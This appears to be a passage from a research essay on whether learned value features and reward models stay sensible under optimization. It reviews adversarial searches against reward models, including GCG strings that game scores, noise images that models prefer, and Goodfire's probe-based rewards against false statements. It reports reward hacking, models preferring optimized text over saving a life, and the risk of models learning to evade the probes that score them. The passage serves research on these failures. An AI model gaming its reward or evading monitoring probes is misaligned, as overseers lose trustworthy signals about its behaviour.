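The image experiments had another advantage: people can see at once that static is not a starfish. One commenter in the dispute over faces pointed out that people recognize faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognizing good outcomes. The training data could therefore include outcomes that look wonderful to people, and to a machine trained on their judgements, but are actually awful. Another commenter replied that people do make mistakes about faces, though they agree about them far more than they do about values. To separate the two sources of error, let $J$ be the value that people would assign to an outcome after looking at it:

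$$U' - U = (U' - J) + (J - U).$$

As before, $U'$ is the learned value and $U$ the true one. The image experiments measured only the first difference on the right. Better data and adversarial training can reduce it, but they do so by making the learned value match people's judgments more closely, even where people are wrong. This also limits the test with blind ratings. If a search finds outcomes that the feature and the raters both score too highly, both measurements will keep rising and the search will appear to have succeeded.

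A feature may also respond to text about kindness rather than to kindness itself. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent pain, warns that the label on a sparse autoencoder latent may reflect the textual context instead of a functional state. A feature that detects topic or tone would rank a swindler's affectionate letter above a blunt warning about a gas leak, though the warning is kinder. Researchers can test for this with examples that separate kindness from kind words, just as a photograph of a cow on a beach separates cows from grass. Without such a test, a search is likely to exploit the topic, because a few words can change it. A planner using such a feature would favour futures with a lot of talk about kindness.

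### Searches for the highest score

Christian and colleagues ran a small version of the search that Soares had asked for. They used ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code. Because the researchers tried every token, they know exactly which one scores highest, which nobody knows for images. The highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" for one small model and "freedom" for another model from the same developer. This supports Grace's view, at least when there are so few options.

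The results were odder when the team used a version of GCG to search for longer answers. On the first of these models, "LOVE" scored 4.6. With asterisks around it, which mark bold text, it scored 9.0. A longer search for the best thing ever, started from a row of x's, found an answer that scored 9.7 and included "authentic Love", "imperfections beautiful" and "Cheers friend!" One high-scoring answer about the *worst* thing ever ended in "This famous response WINS!" Many of the answers were ungrammatical, though most were still on topic. This is roughly what the vision results predict for an unconstrained search over responses. The team did not have people rate these longer answers.

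Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people on a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by voting on pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the average agreement was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that minority groups appear unusually often in training examples that people rejected as unsafe. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they weren't voting on moral value alone. Still, a reward model can evidently rank a strange option first even when every option is an ordinary phrase.

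*AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, describes a stronger search, which maximized models' own preferences. The Center asked models which of two experiences they preferred and fitted a score to their choices. The search targeted the models' answers rather than an internal feature, but the two are closely related. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this work, reports that probes on the models' activations predicted 82.9% of preferences, compared with 84.6% for the fitted score.

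When the Center used gradients to adjust the pixels of an image, the result looked like noise to people. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, reports that one open model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, gave the image a preference score that started around −2, passed that of the best natural image at about step 75 and levelled off near 4.5 by step 500. Models described these images as kittens, pandas or a smiling woman with a baby, and ranked them above 97% to 100% of 644 written descriptions, which included "cancer is cured". Soares's side would have predicted this result from the fooling images of 2014.

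Optimizing text for the same kind of target gave readable results. The Center used reinforcement learning to train text that models would prefer, and one result described sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The training involved more constraints than the image search. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a polemical blog post by theposthumanist, reports that the readable scenes came from a version that required the text to describe something feasible, and that text looked alien without this requirement. If that is accurate, the constraint made the text readable, much as natural-image constraints did for pictures. The preferences were still not sensible, since models in contrived tests chose the optimized text over saving a human life.

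The Center for AI Safety regards changes in other measures as evidence that the search affected something real. Models shown the images rated their own wellbeing at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3, and wrote more positive text. When three models could choose repeatedly among four hidden options, they picked the one that led to these images 61% to 82% of the time. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. However, all these measures come from the model the search targeted. If an image of noise makes a model respond as if it were looking at kittens, its self-reports and choices should change too. Other models offer a more independent check, and an image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

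These experiments also concern what a model appears to like, not what people value. Even what the model likes is uncertain. In an interview about the study for Gioino's (2026) *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo said it was unclear whether such systems express their own feelings or play the part of a helpful assistant.

### Internal features as rewards

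The blog post *The Poison Is the Medicine* describes an experiment closer to maximizing a value feature. It combined five directions in models' activations, including pleasant against unpleasant and helpful against helpless, into one reward, with weights chosen to match the Center's results. A small language model then trained for 500 steps to write text that would raise this reward in three other models at once. The samples are readable and cheerful, and mostly announce good news such as a new job. One contradicts itself, with a speaker who is "going to be a dad" to a girl who is already four months old.

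This is weak evidence that such a search stays sensible. The post presents a few samples without blind ratings. The reward reached 0.99, which is probably not extreme because it combines scores measured in standard deviations. Using three models may also have helped, since text that exploited a quirk of one might have failed on the others. The samples also illustrate the difference between a topic and a value, since they mention happy events but writing them didn't improve anyone's life.

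The most careful experiment is by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, and wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false statements. Their method has four stages:

1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answers, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
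3. Further probes estimate how well the response dealt with the false claim. The reward is their score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The probes that gave the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. The ratings for readability and relevance constrained it further, because an unreadable correction would receive little reward even if the probes scored it highly.

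After 360 training steps, and with the best of 32 candidate responses chosen for each doubtful claim, the complete system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from training, which made Gemma's answers more accurate even without corrections, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Optimization produced only part of the improvement, since the untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already made roughly 31% fewer false statements.

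Prasad and colleagues checked for several undesirable ways the model could have achieved this result. Its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it was not just saying less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's answer in about half (50.9%) of 1,000 pairs. Most scores on standard tests barely changed, though one fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Occasionally, repeated corrections pushed an answer so far from ordinary text that it broke down.

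The main check was not fully independent, because Gemini labeled the probes' training data and then judged the final results using the same prompts and tools. The check would therefore miss any error that Gemini and the probes shared. To reduce this risk, the team checked many of the labels by hand.

They also tested stronger selection by choosing among up to 256 responses from the untrained model. The share of false claims that the responses handled properly was still rising at 256, with no sign that the highest-scoring responses were getting worse. Selecting responses by Gemma's own written grades improved the results only slightly, and the probes' choices were nearly 15 percentage points better. This is good evidence that the features contain useful information that the model's output doesn't show. But choosing the best of 256 samples is mild optimization, because it can make a response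 at most 256 times as likely. The string of affectionate words in the earlier example would still have a chance of less than one in three million.

Freezing the model that the probes read appears to matter. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe stays largely reliable when its score is used as a reward, as long as no gradient passes through it. Training then uses the score without information about which changes to the activations would raise it. A search over pixels has that information at every step, which may be one reason it finds errors so quickly. The paper also cites less encouraging work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. Probes for that kind of task could still distinguish cheating from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse, so success with a narrow feature may not extend to a broad one.

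Feature rewards are cheap to compute, which will encourage developers to try maximizing value features. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They hope to apply the method to sycophancy, which is a broader target than factual accuracy. They also acknowledge that with more optimization, evading the probes might become easier for the model than learning the intended behaviour. We have found no experiment that maximizes a broad value feature, such as kindness or human flourishing, under strong optimization and checks the results independently.
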